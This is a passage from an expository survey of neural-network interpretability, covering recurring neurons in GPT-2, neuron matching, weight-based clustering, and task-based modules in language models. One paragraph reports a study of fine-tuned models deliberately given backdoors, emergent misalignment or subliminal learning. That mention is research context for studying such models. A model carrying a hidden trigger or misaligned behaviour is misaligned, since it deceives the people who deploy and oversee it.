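The same team used matching to transfer a change from one network to another. They repeatedly removed the smallest weights from a network, leaving a sparse pattern of connections. They then reordered this pattern to fit a second network and applied it to that network's starting weights. The second network trained to the same accuracy as the original unpruned one. An experimenter can therefore use matching to target corresponding parts of different networks, at least when the target is a large set of connections.

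### Neurons that recur in GPT-2

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* counts the neurons that recur across five GPT2-medium models that differed only in their seeds. The researchers recorded every neuron's activity over 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four. The partner could be in any layer, and several neurons could share it, so matches were easier to find than under one-to-one matching.

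They also controlled for the possibility that neurons in two networks correlate strongly even though the networks represent the same information along different axes. For example, suppose one network has one neuron for French text and one for legal text, while a second network has one neuron for the sum of these two signals and one for their difference. If the signals are uncorrelated and have equal variance, each neuron in the second network has a correlation of about 0.71 or −0.71 with each neuron in the first.

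As a baseline, the team mixed the neurons of each layer at random, which approximates a rotation, and looked for the best match among the mixed directions. A neuron's excess correlation is

ϱ = average over the other models of (best match with a neuron − best match with a mixed direction)

The team called a neuron universal if ϱ was above 0.5, but noted that there is no principled threshold. In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons qualified, a little over 1 per cent. The share was 4.16 per cent in GPT2-small and 1.26 per cent in Pythia-160m, another small language model.

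Real neurons fit much better than mixtures of neurons do, so the individual axes match for universal neurons. The other neurons may still carry shared information in a different arrangement. The paper cites experiments that joined parts of separately trained networks with a linear map and lost little performance, which suggests that whole spaces agree better than single axes do. Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion earlier about image networks.

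These percentages are far below the 99 per cent that Schlegel and colleagues estimated for the fruit fly, although that team compared neurons by shape and connections rather than activity. A looser threshold would raise the GPT-2 figures, but the typical GPT-2 neuron has no counterpart as clear as a fly neuron's.

The few neurons that recur are fairly easy to describe. The most common kind fires for one word or part of a word, and most of these are in the first two layers. A subgroup responds to single letters, and neurons for 18 of the 26 letters recur across networks. Other neurons respond to the previous token, to position in the text, to grammatical features such as plurals, or to topics such as places in Canada.

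Many neurons that recur across separately trained networks also have near-duplicates within the same network. Researchers found 105 neurons that respond to the token marking the beginning of a text. With so many candidates, it may make little sense to ask which one matches a particular neuron in another model. It may be better to compare small groups of neurons, much as some fly cell types contain several neurons per hemisphere.

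Universal neurons also tend to have larger weights than other neurons, and they are usually inactive but occasionally respond strongly. A researcher with only one network could use these properties to guess which neurons would recur in other networks, without knowing what they respond to.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five models through training. Universal neurons appeared early and became more numerous, especially in deeper layers, and more than 80 per cent were still universal at the next stage examined. Ablating them significantly raised the models' loss. Some of that increase is expected because these neurons have larger weights, so it doesn't show that recurrence across models itself makes a neuron important.

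### Families that a program can read from the weights

Some broader categories of neuron recur across networks more reliably than individual neurons do. For a neuron with output vector w, the list Uw gives its direct effect on the score of every token. Some neurons strongly raise the scores of a few related tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050, and barely affect the rest. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* calls these prediction neurons. Suppression neurons lower the scores of a group of related tokens.

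A program can recognise both kinds from the shape of the list, without information about which tokens are affected. High kurtosis means that a few tokens are affected much more than the others, and the skew shows whether their scores mostly go up or down.

In all five seeds of GPT2-medium, prediction neurons became more and more common after the middle of the network, and suppression neurons became much more common at the very end. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion weights had largely the same pattern.

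These families are closer to landmarks than individually matched neurons are. They recur across seeds and network sizes, and an experimenter can easily switch off their members. But the label is coarse and, like the list it comes from, already partly describes function.

It remains unclear how often individual neurons recur in larger language models. The share that recur is lower in GPT2-medium than in GPT2-small, but size may not explain the difference, because Pythia-160m is about as small as GPT2-small and has a share close to GPT2-medium's. To settle the question, researchers need several large models that differ only in their seeds. Work on merging now extends to models with billions of weights (Li and Shen, 2026), but a successful merger would not show how many individual neurons have counterparts.

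### Fine-tuned models keep their parent's numbering

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, usually on a smaller and more specialised dataset. It starts from the original model's weights and keeps the neurons in the same order, so neuron 2760 in layer 28 of the original model is still neuron 2760 in layer 28 of the fine-tuned model. Researchers can compare the two models directly, without an assignment algorithm to match their neurons.

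Fine-tuning could change a neuron's function even though its address stays the same. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in several fine-tuned models with its version in the base model. The fine-tuned models had deliberately been given unwanted behaviour. Some had backdoors, which make a model behave differently when a hidden trigger appears. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to other bad behaviour, or subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. Shone and Dunlap conclude that fine-tuning reuses neuron functions from pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text.

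Earlier descriptions of a parent model's neurons are therefore a sensible starting point for studying models derived from it. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has the "John" neuron, was fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B, so researchers can look for that neuron at the same address in the parent.

Networks can share a neuron order even if they separate long before training ends. Sharma and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers copied a partly trained network and trained the copies separately. Copies made after about 3 per cent of training on CIFAR-10, or 20 per cent on ImageNet, could later merge without a large barrier. A reordering that aligned one of these copies with an outside network also aligned the others with it.

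Networks descended from the same model can therefore share a neuron numbering. This is useful because many people fine-tune the same few public models, but it doesn't extend to a model trained from new random weights.

### Correspondence without an independent marker

Matching partly passes the readability test. A program can label a neuron "the counterpart of A's neuron 2760" before anyone knows what either neuron does. But it chooses the counterpart by comparing activity or weights, which researchers also use to work out a neuron's function.

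Researchers identify VIP cells by a gene, so the cells' shared response to faint stripes was a real finding. But if researchers pair neurons in artificial networks because they fire for the same text, they can't present that similarity as a discovery. They need separate evidence, such as the effects of ablating each neuron. They could also match neurons by their weights and then compare activations, but weights determine how a neuron responds to a given input, so the two are less independent than a gene and a visual response.

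Researchers can usually find a model's neurons again in its fine-tuned descendants, but most are hard to find in models trained from different seeds. Once researchers have matched a neuron, they can easily target it. If the match is wrong, however, they will intervene on the wrong neuron, and artificial networks have no marker gene to reveal the mistake.

To name neurons by matching, somebody must also have already described neurons in one of the two networks. Without those descriptions, even a perfect pairing provides no names to transfer, and it doesn't divide the neurons within either network into groups.

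## Clusters of neurons found in the weights

A researcher with only one network can still divide its neurons into groups by finding which ones connect strongly to each other. Researchers hope that each tightly connected group does one part of the network's job, so that people can study the groups one at a time. Most of this work dates from 2018 to 2023 and concerns small image classifiers. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) measured how well these networks divide into such groups.

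### Turning a network into a graph

In mathematics, a graph is a set of nodes joined by links. Filan and colleagues make every neuron a node, including the input pixels and the outputs. They link neurons in neighbouring layers, and the strength of each link is the absolute value of the weight, so −0.9 counts as much as 0.9. In a convolutional network, each filter is a node, and the strength of a link is the sum of the absolute values of the weights that connect two filters.

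For a group of neurons X, let W(X, X̄) be the total strength of the links from X to the rest of the network. The volume, vol(X), adds up the link strengths of every neuron in X, so a link inside the group counts twice, once for each end. The normalised cut of a division into k groups is

n-cut = Σ W(Xᵢ, X̄ᵢ) / vol(Xᵢ)

Each term is the share of a group's link strength that leaves the group. A low n-cut means that the network divides well.

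Suppose neurons a and c are in one layer and b and d are in the next. The links a–b and c–d have strength 0.9, and the cross links a–d and c–b have strength 0.1. Every neuron's links add up to 1, so the groups {a, b} and {c, d} each have a volume of 2. The links between the groups add up to 0.2, so the n-cut is 0.2/2 + 0.2/2 = 0.2. If all four links have strength 0.5, the links between the groups add up to 1 and the n-cut is 1. Grouping the neurons by layer instead gives an n-cut of 2, the highest possible value for two groups, because neurons in the same layer have no links to each other.

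Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, so Filan and colleagues approximate it with normalised spectral clustering. If A is the table of link strengths and D is a diagonal matrix with each neuron's total, the algorithm starts from

L = I − D⁻¹A

where I is the identity matrix. An eigenvector of L is a list with one number per neuron that L only rescales, by a factor called the eigenvalue. When the eigenvalue is small, neurons with strong links have similar numbers. In the first example above, one eigenvector gives every neuron the number 1 and has an eigenvalue of 0, which tells us nothing. The next gives 1 to a and b and −1 to c and d, and its eigenvalue is 0.2. Sorting the neurons by that number recovers the two groups. For k groups, the algorithm takes the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, treats each neuron's k numbers as coordinates, and groups nearby points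 with a standard method called k-means.

Reordering a layer's neurons doesn't change which of them end up together.

### Separating arrangement from unevenness

A network can have a low n-cut just because a few of its weights are much larger than the rest. To control for this, Filan and colleagues randomly shuffle the weights within each layer, which keeps the values but destroys their arrangement, and then cluster the shuffled network.

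There are six ways to place two links of 0.9 and two of 0.1 in the four-neuron network. In two of them, the strong links join separate pairs of neurons and the best n-cut is 0.2. In the other four, the strong links share a neuron, and no division into two groups scores below about 1.05. The low score therefore depends on the arrangement, but a third of all shuffles would match it, so in a network this small it could easily arise by chance.

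For most networks, the team made 50 shuffles, so a network that scores below all of them has a p-value of about 0.02. Watanabe and colleagues had grouped neurons by their connections in 2018, but without comparing the results to shuffles.

### What training does to the n-cut

The simplest networks were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. They had four hidden layers of 256 neurons each and learned to classify either handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). The larger, convolutional VGG networks learned to classify images from CIFAR-10. The main results come from dividing each network into 12 clusters.

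Filan and colleagues also varied the training, using dropout and pruning. Dropout switches off random neurons at each step, which discourages the network from relying on any one of them. Pruning removes the smallest weights, here until only 10 per cent remain. They tried pruning because pressure to limit the number of connections may have made biological networks modular. Each row of the table shows averages over five networks.

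| Network | Training | n-cut | n-cut of shuffles | Networks below all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | Plain | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, MNIST | Dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, MNIST | Pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, MNIST | Dropout and pruning | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Plain | 8.19 | 3.82 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Dropout | 8.84 | 8.28 | 0 of 5 |
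| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Pruning | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Dropout and pruning | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

Dividing an n-cut by the number of clusters gives the average share of a cluster's connection strength that goes to other clusters. For the MLPs, this share was 85 to 87 per cent before training, 84 per cent after plain training, and 70 per cent with dropout and pruning. The clustering is real in the sense that shuffling the weights destroys it, but even in the best case most of the connection strength runs between clusters. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the study that used four clusters, describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic".

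The VGG results are mixed. Without dropout, the shuffled networks were far more clusterable than the real ones. With dropout and L2 regularisation (a penalty on large weights), the usual way to train this network, only one in five was more clusterable than all its shuffled versions. Adding pruning raised that to four in five, but the team notes that people don't normally prune these networks.

Filan and colleagues then took six networks that others had trained on ImageNet and compared each with 100 shuffles. Each network had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of its shuffles, but the differences were small. ResNet-50 had an n-cut of 4.125, against an average of 4.185 for its shuffles. That gap of about 1.4 per cent is significant only because the shuffles hardly varied. Inception-V3 had the lowest n-cut, 2.91, probably because its designers built it with separate branches.

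Two choices in the method also affect the results. With 4, 7 or 10 clusters, at least 37 of 40 pruned MLPs were more clusterable than all their shuffled versions, but none were with two clusters. Some MLPs trained with L2 regularisation had an n-cut near zero because a few small groups of neurons were almost disconnected from the rest. The team retrained until this no longer happened, so the published L2 averages exclude some of the networks that training produced.

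### Is it learning that produces the clusters?

To test whether clusters are a side effect of adjusting weights many times, regardless of learning, the team trained MLPs on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels, too many to memorise. The n-cut stayed at its pre-training level, and after pruning it was no lower than that of the shuffles. With only 3,000 noise images, all ten networks trained without dropout memorised the labels and had lower n-cuts than their shuffles. Clusters therefore seem to come with learning, even when the network can only memorise labels.

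The task matters too, although less clearly. In the "halves" datasets, each image is two narrow pictures side by side. In one version, both pictures belong to the same category, which is the answer. In the other, the categories are independent and the answer is the last digit of the sum of their numbers. A network could solve this second version by processing each half separately and combining the results at the end. After pruning, the MNIST networks for the second version had an n-cut of 8.46, against 9.18 for their shuffles, while those for the first version had 8.92 against 9.04. With pictures of clothes, the gap was also larger for the second version, but its n-cut was slightly higher than the first version's.

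A different test gave evidence against the idea that clusters specialise in kinds of input. The team mixed MNIST with pictures of vertical lines that the network had to count. If some neurons had handled digits and others lines, the mixture should have produced a lower n-cut than either dataset alone, but its n-cut fell between the two.

### Training networks to have clusters

If ordinary training produces weak clusters, perhaps a small change can strengthen them. Filan and colleagues tried two.

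The first is a regulariser, an extra penalty during training. In the four-neuron example, the second eigenvalue equalled the n-cut. In larger graphs the match is looser, but low eigenvalues still mean that the graph is easy to divide, so the team penalised the second, third and fourth eigenvalues. Rescaling a ReLU neuron changes the graph but not what the network computes, and training would lower the penalty this way. To prevent this, the team reset each neuron's input weights to a fixed length after every step. Ordinary training doesn't reward such rescaling, but an n-cut still partly reflects the arbitrary scale of the weights.

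They tested the regulariser on small MLPs with three hidden layers of 64 neurons. With pruning, the n-cut fell from 7.11 to 5.51, and the number of networks with a lower n-cut than all their shuffled versions rose from four to seven out of ten. Test accuracy fell from 93.4 to 89.6 per cent, a nontrivial loss. Without pruning, accuracy held up and the n-cut fell, but only one network in ten had a lower n-cut than all its shuffled versions.

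The second method changes the starting weights and then trains as usual. It gives each hidden neuron one of ten tags at random, multiplies the weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6, and multiplies those between neurons with the same tag by 4.6, which keeps the average size of the weights the same. Pruned MLPs trained on MNIST from these starting weights had an n-cut of 5.75, against 9.20 for shuffled versions of them. They were as accurate as ordinary ones. A milder version of the method had little effect on convolutional networks.

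These tags might serve as landmarks because, like a neuron's lineage in a fly, they exist before the neuron computes anything. A designer could give every network the same tags, but neurons with tag 3 might still do different jobs in two networks, since nothing in the method links a tag to a task.

### Do the clusters do anything?

A cluster in the weights is only useful to a researcher if its neurons also do something together. In a first test, reported in the 2020 version of the study, the researchers ablated clusters one layer at a time in a network trained on Fashion-MNIST. Some pieces clearly mattered, but many were tiny or made less than one percentage point of difference. The researchers write that their paper provides "almost no understanding" of what particular modules do.

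Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, made the test systematic. They clustered networks as before, split each cluster by layer, and compared every piece with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. They measured two properties:

- Importance is the drop in accuracy when the researchers ablate the group.
- Coherence is the degree to which the group's neurons respond to the same thing. The main measure, the visualisation score, comes from searching for a single image that excites the whole group as strongly as possible. Another is the class range, the difference between the category that suffers most from ablating the group and the one that suffers least.

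The class range should be high if a cluster specialises in, say, recognising cats.

Hod and colleagues tested whether each division as a whole contained more high-scoring clusters than chance would produce, rather than counting how many individual clusters passed. For divisions based on weights, they ran ten tests of each measure, covering five networks or groups of networks and two ways of clustering. The divisions passed nine of the ten tests for importance and seven for the visualisation score, but only two for the class range. Clusters thus seem to share some visual feature more often than they specialise in a category.

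A division can pass the test even if half its pieces are less important than every random group. For each piece, let p be its rank among the 19 random groups, from 0.025 if it is more important than all of them to 0.975 if it is less important than all of them. The test averages −log p over the pieces and compares the result with 0.98, the value expected by chance. If a division has two pieces, one at each extreme, its average is (3.69 + 0.03)/2 = 1.86, far above 0.98.

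In six of the ten importance tests, ablating a typical cluster did less damage than ablating an average random group. When the VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 were clustered as a whole, ablating the typical cluster did about half as much damage. The method can find some unusually important groups, but researchers shouldn't expect a randomly chosen cluster to be one of them.

Another worry is that the neurons in a cluster may be redundant, since near-copies would form a coherent group without performing a distinct task. Hod and colleagues reply that clusters based on correlated activity, which should pick up copies more easily, did no better overall than clusters based on weights. This makes redundancy less likely to be the whole explanation but doesn't rule it out.

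The most convincing example comes from the halves task with sums. In the first layer, almost every cluster responded mainly to one half of the image, which is a division that a person can name. Random groups showed this preference much less. But the researchers knew what to look for because they had built the task, and their method cannot show what an unfamiliar cluster does.

### Tests with a known answer

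Tasks with a known structure also allow a stricter test of whether that structure can be found in the weights at all. In *Neural Sculpting*, Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023) trained networks on a function with four binary inputs and four binary outputs. The first two outputs depend only on the first two inputs, and the last two outputs only on the last two inputs, so the function divides perfectly into two parts. All the networks learned it without errors.

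For each input-output pair, the team multiplied the absolute weights along every path between the two and added up the products. If the weights reflected the task, the totals should have been clearly lower for unrelated pairs. They were lower in networks with one hidden layer, but in all six designs with two or three hidden layers, a statistical test did not distinguish related pairs from unrelated ones.

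One possible reason is that absolute values hide cancellation. If one path carries +1 times an input and another carries −1 times the same input, the input has no effect on the output, but their absolute values add up to 2. The graphs that Filan and colleagues used also discard signs, so they could contain strong links that make no difference to the output.

A second function sent all its information through three intermediate values and then through two. Networks with hidden layers of just three and two neurons could learn it, but wider networks spread the computation over nearly all their neurons.

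Patil and colleagues recovered the structure by pruning much more thoroughly. They repeatedly removed neurons, then connections, retraining the network after each removal, until it could no longer match its original accuracy. When the task was to name two digits shown side by side, this produced two completely separate modules in 33 of 36 trials. The approach is useful for finding out how a task divides, but less useful for studying an existing network, because the repeated pruning and retraining turn it into a different one.

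The score for choosing the number of clusters compares distances within clusters to those expected by chance. Even in these sparse networks, it fails if all the neurons in a layer belong together or if each belongs on its own, so the method includes a separate test for those two cases. In a harder task with digits and logic, the method found the output modules reliably but usually lumped the middle layers into a single group.

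In *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of more than 300 works on interpretability, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) had already concluded that dividing trained networks into modules, whether by activity or by weights, had "very limited success". Their conclusion is somewhat more credible because Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the survey, also worked on the studies by Filan and by Hod. Räuker and colleagues suggest combining such methods with training that encourages modules.

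### Has anyone tried this on language models?

Current large language models have been only partly examined for clusters of neurons in their weights. No published study seems to have clustered all the neurons in such a model by connection strength and compared the result with shuffled weights, as Filan and colleagues did for other networks.

One obstacle to finding clusters in a transformer's weights is that neurons in different layers communicate through the residual stream, so no single weight joins them. A researcher could instead use the dot product g·w, where w is the earlier neuron's output vector and g is the later neuron's gate vector. Rotating the stream doesn't change this number. But this method links every neuron to every neuron in all later layers, which makes about 100 billion links in Llama-3.1-8B. It also leaves out everything that attention heads move from one token to another.

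*Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models*, from a 2022 training programme for alignment researchers, examined Meta's OPT models to see whether larger networks might be modular by default. *Modularity in Transformers* (2024) studied the language model Mistral 7B and an image transformer. It used MoEfication, which sorts the neurons of an MLP block into "experts" so that only some experts have to run, and found evidence of clusters specific to certain tasks. Neurons in the same block have no direct connections to each other, so these experts are a different kind of group from n-cut clusters. *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (2025) tried clustering by weights and by gradients, the signals that training uses to change the weights, and reports that neither helped with modularity across clusters.

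More recent work mostly uses evidence other than the weights or groups parts larger than neurons. Shilov and colleagues grouped Llama neurons by their influence on prompts. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) clusters the 144 attention heads of GPT-2. It links two heads if its method selects at least one of three channels between them. It scores a division by its modularity, which is the share of link strength inside groups minus the share expected by chance. For the four-neuron example, this is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and for four equal links it is 0. GPT-2's heads formed five communities with a modularity of 0.283.

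A positive modularity score isn't strong evidence by itself, because an algorithm that searches for the best division will usually find some modularity even in a random graph. *Transformer Connectomics* (2026), which groups attention heads by how their activity correlates, therefore rewires the links between heads at random and clusters the heads again, much as Filan and colleagues did with weights.

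The five GPT-2 communities are fairly stable when the clustering algorithm is rerun with different seeds. Nine of ten runs produced five communities and one produced six, and all five induction heads (heads that help to continue a repeated sequence) were always in the same community. But every run used the same trained model. To find out whether the communities recur across training runs, researchers would have to cluster separately trained copies of GPT-2 and match the results. Filan and Hod had five networks for many of their designs and could have matched clusters across them, but they compared only the scores.

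## Groups of neurons found from activity and tasks

Filan and Hod started with clusters in the weights and then had to test whether the clusters had a function. Other researchers start with a set of tasks, find out which neurons the network uses for each one, and compare the groups of neurons. If the network uses many of the same neurons for related tasks but not for unrelated ones, those neurons form a functional module.

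Which neurons a network uses for a task depends on what "use" means. Researchers can measure activity, but a neuron may respond strongly without affecting the output. Ablation measures the effect directly, but each neuron or group needs a separate run. Attribution uses gradients to estimate the effects of all the neurons at once. Researchers can also learn a mask that selects a part of the network able to do the task alone.

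Most teams measure the overlap between two sets of neurons with the Jaccard index, which Yao and colleagues applied to lists of neighbouring cells in the mouse atlas. If one task uses neurons 1 to 4 and another uses neurons 3 to 6, they share two of the six neurons, so the index is 0.33.

### Does a network reuse its parts?

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) tested whether a network reuses one module when it needs the same operation in two places, as a programmer would call one addition function twice. They looked for modules among weights rather than neurons because two operations can use the same neuron but reach it by different weights.

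They first trained a network, froze its weights and chose a target task. They then gave each weight a number lᵢ that determines the probability that the mask keeps it, starting at 0.9. A second round of training sampled masks, ran the masked network and adjusted these numbers to reduce

loss on the target task + α Σ lᵢ

The second term favors masks that drop weights the task doesn't need, and α sets its strength. The final mask keeps every weight with a probability above 0.5. The mask can't rescale weights, because rescaling might give the network a new function.

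In one experiment, networks learned to add or multiply two numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the answer. The masks for the two operations overlapped less in the hidden layers than near the input and output, so the networks had partly separated the operations.

In another experiment, networks received four numbers and had to return a + b and c + d. Feedforward networks handled one sum at a time, so they could have used a single adder for both, but they learned addition twice. When the team removed all the weights in the mask for a + b, accuracy on a + b fell from 100 to 20 per cent, while accuracy on c + d was still 94 per cent. Recurrent networks, which process their input over several steps, also learned addition twice. After the same removal, their accuracy was 2 per cent on a + b and 100 per cent on c + d.

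Whether two tasks shared weights depended more on having the same inputs and outputs than on needing the same calculation. Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is hard to learn because the same weights would have to both carry numbers to a common adder and do the arithmetic.

Choosing which weights to keep is a kind of training, so a mask might pick out a part that could do the task but that the full network doesn't rely on. The removal test largely rules this out for the sums. Because choosing a mask is a kind of training, a label such as "the adder" can also fit several separate parts of one network.

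### Grouping by inputs or by outputs

Researchers can also group neurons by how similar they are, without choosing a task for each group. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) compares two kinds of similarity measure. Upstream measures compare how neurons respond to the input, and downstream measures compare their effects on the output or the error. For example, the "John" neuron in Llama could be in different groups under the two kinds of measure.

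The team trained 270 small networks on handwritten digits and kept the 249 that reached at least 80 per cent accuracy. They grouped the neurons in each hidden layer using four upstream and four downstream measures. The upstream measures mostly produced similar groupings, as did the downstream measures, but the upstream groupings had little in common with the downstream ones. Much of the similarity among the downstream groupings was also present in 500 untrained networks, so that part was not learned.

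Dropout strengthened the groups more than any other regularisation Lange and colleagues tried, because neurons within a group became near-copies of each other. They had expected dropout to weaken the groups by spreading functions over more neurons. They suggest that the near-copies may also explain why dropout made clusters in the weights clearer.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, used an upstream approach on three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. They recorded each neuron's average activity on a varied set of instructions. An algorithm then sorted the neurons and the instructions into K modules at the same time, so that each module paired a set of neurons U with a set of instructions S. It searched for a high value of ξ × B, where ξ is the average activity of neurons on the instructions in their own module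 and

B = K / Σ 1 / (|Uₖ| |Sₖ|)

B is higher when modules are similar in size. With 100 neurons and 100 instructions, B is 2,500 for two modules of 50 by 50, but only about 2 for one module of 99 by 99 and one of 1 by 1.

The modules received labels such as mathematics, programming and writing. With K = 10, the 3-billion-weight model had one module for algorithmic programming. With K = 20, this split into narrower modules, including one for analysing and debugging code. In the largest model, a simple classifier identified an instruction's category 82 per cent of the time from the average activity of 15 modules. The figure was 79 per cent with modules from k-means, the best of five standard clustering methods in that comparison.

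The modules therefore contain information about an instruction's topic, but a list of the instruction's words might also predict its category. The main experiments included no ablation, so it is unclear whether the model needs a module for its supposed function. The method also partly determines the result, because it assigns every neuron to exactly one module and B penalises modules of very different sizes.

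Measures based on activity also need an untrained network for comparison. *Modularity in Transformers* selected neurons that were unusually active on particular kinds of text, both in Mistral 7B and in a copy with random weights. Kinds of text that shared many neurons in the trained model also tended to share many in the random one. Since a random network has no skills, some of the overlap must come from the texts themselves. Training preserved or increased the overlap between closely related sources, such as two collections of medical papers, and reduced the highest overlaps between unrelated sources. Yu and colleagues did not include an untrained model in their main comparisons.

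### Do a model's modules follow the human division of skills?

Brain scans show that humans use partly separate brain networks for language, formal reasoning, reasoning about other people's minds and reasoning about physical objects. Two teams have looked for a similar division in language models and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, studied three related models with about 7 billion weights each: Llama, Llama-Chat and Vicuna. They took up to 100 questions from each of 174 multiple-choice datasets and had GPT-3.5 choose which of 53 skills, such as planning or empathy, each question required. They then pruned the model separately for each dataset, removing the weights that mattered least to it. Their "modules" are whole weight matrices, seven in each layer. The importance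 of a matrix for a dataset is

(1 − |change in accuracy|) × share of the matrix's weights that survive pruning

They linked skills that depended on the same matrices, divided the skills into communities, and compared these communities with four categories from psychology: memory and attention, executive function, language, and social cognition. The adjusted Rand index measures how well two groupings agree, where 1 is a perfect match and about 0 is what chance would produce. It stayed between about −0.05 and 0.08 for all three models, however much the team pruned.

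Bhandari and colleagues also sorted the matrices into communities, which did differ in their mix of skills. But fine-tuning the community that best fitted a dataset's skills was not clearly better than fine-tuning random matrices. The random matrices were of the same kind as the community's and only a layer or two away from them, so this test could have missed any specialisation that neighbouring layers share.

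Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, looked at individual neurons in six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. They used 46 tasks, each consisting of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers. One arithmetic pair is "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". For each neuron, they calculated

attribution = (activation on original − activation on alternative) × gradient

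where the gradient is the rate at which the neuron's activation shifts the model towards the original answer. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.0 after "the keys" and 0.5 after "the key", and each unit of activation raises the score of "are" over "is" by 0.4. Its attribution is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. A neuron that responds equally to both versions gets 0, however active it is.

For each task, the team kept the top 0.1 per cent of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. The average Jaccard index was 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. Since the sets are equal in size, 12.9 per cent means that two tasks share a little under a quarter of their top neurons. Even the average for different domains is far above the index of about 0.05 per cent expected for random sets of this size.

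To test whether the neurons matter, the team took the top neurons for one task and, while the model did a different task, replaced their activations with the ones they would have had on the alternative version of the problem. The table shows the results by domain, averaged over the six models.

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
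|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The difference in lost accuracy was significant for every domain except social reasoning (p = 0.074). An algorithm that grouped the tasks only by their shared neurons largely recovered the four domains (adjusted Rand index = 0.78).

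The intervention is harsher than ordinary ablation because it feeds the model evidence for the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, the team also tried mean ablation, which only removes information. The loss within the domain was then 8.0 points instead of 32.9 for formal reasoning, and 1.8 instead of 14.9 for physical reasoning. These losses were still larger than in other domains, but the model could evidently solve most problems without these neurons.

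### Why the two studies disagree

The main reason is probably the size of the units. Suppose mathematics needs half the weights in a matrix and social reasoning needs the other half. Bhandari and colleagues' measure would give both a share of 0.5, so they would appear to use the matrix equally even though they have no weights in common.

Han and colleagues found roughly this arrangement. Neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle-to-late layers, but mostly differed from one domain to another. The separation was clearest among the neurons with the strongest effects. Overlap within domains was 5.4 times the overlap between domains for the top 0.05 per cent of neurons, but only 1.4 times for the top 5 per cent. Some of that drop is inevitable as the sets grow, but treating each matrix as one unit would dilute the difference even more.

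The two studies also used different tasks. Bhandari and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, which can require reading, memory and reasoning together, and relied on GPT-3.5 to label the skills each question needed. Han and colleagues built or adapted problems with two versions that differ in one relevant respect. The models Han and colleagues tested were also larger and could solve most of the tasks, so model size or ability may have contributed to the disagreement.

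The 2025 result is therefore some evidence against a human-like division among whole weight matrices, but very weak evidence against one among neurons. The 2026 result is much better evidence for specialised neurons, but the match with the brain is less certain than the match with the four categories. Han and colleagues acknowledge that many of their tasks have not been tested against human brain responses. They assigned some tasks to a brain network based on what that network is generally known to do.

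### Could shared words or formats explain the overlap?

Tasks in the same domain might share neurons because their prompts use similar words. Physical problems mention objects and materials, while social ones mention people and feelings.

Han and colleagues checked this by grouping the tasks by their prompts instead of their neurons. The adjusted Rand index was much lower than the 0.78 for neurons: 0.12 with word counts, 0.36 with average word vectors, 0.39 with a model that represents the meaning of whole sentences, and 0.04 with Qwen's own input vectors for the tokens.

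They also estimated how much more two tasks overlap when they belong to the same domain, holding the similarity of their prompts constant. The increase was between 0.38 and 0.47 standard deviations when they measured similarity by word counts, word vectors or Qwen's input vectors, but only 0.14 when they measured it by sentence meaning. The smaller increase is still significant, but it suggests that a good part of the overlap is associated with what the prompts are about.

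The team also ran the same analysis on GPT-2 small. It answered both versions correctly for 77 per cent of the language pairs, but for less than 10 per cent of the pairs in each reasoning domain, where chance is 25 per cent. Its neurons separated language from reasoning but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. Han and colleagues conclude that the modules depend on a model's ability to solve the tasks. However, GPT-2 small is also about 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models, and it usually preferred the same answer for both versions of a problem, so attribution has little to detect. A large model that failed the tasks would be a better control.

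The format of the prompts is harder to rule out. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two solved examples before the problem. Three of the nine social tasks have a similar template, and most of the arithmetic tasks end in a number. Attribution compares two versions with the same template, which excludes neurons that respond only to the template. But neurons that help produce a particular kind of answer, such as a number, could still count as shared.

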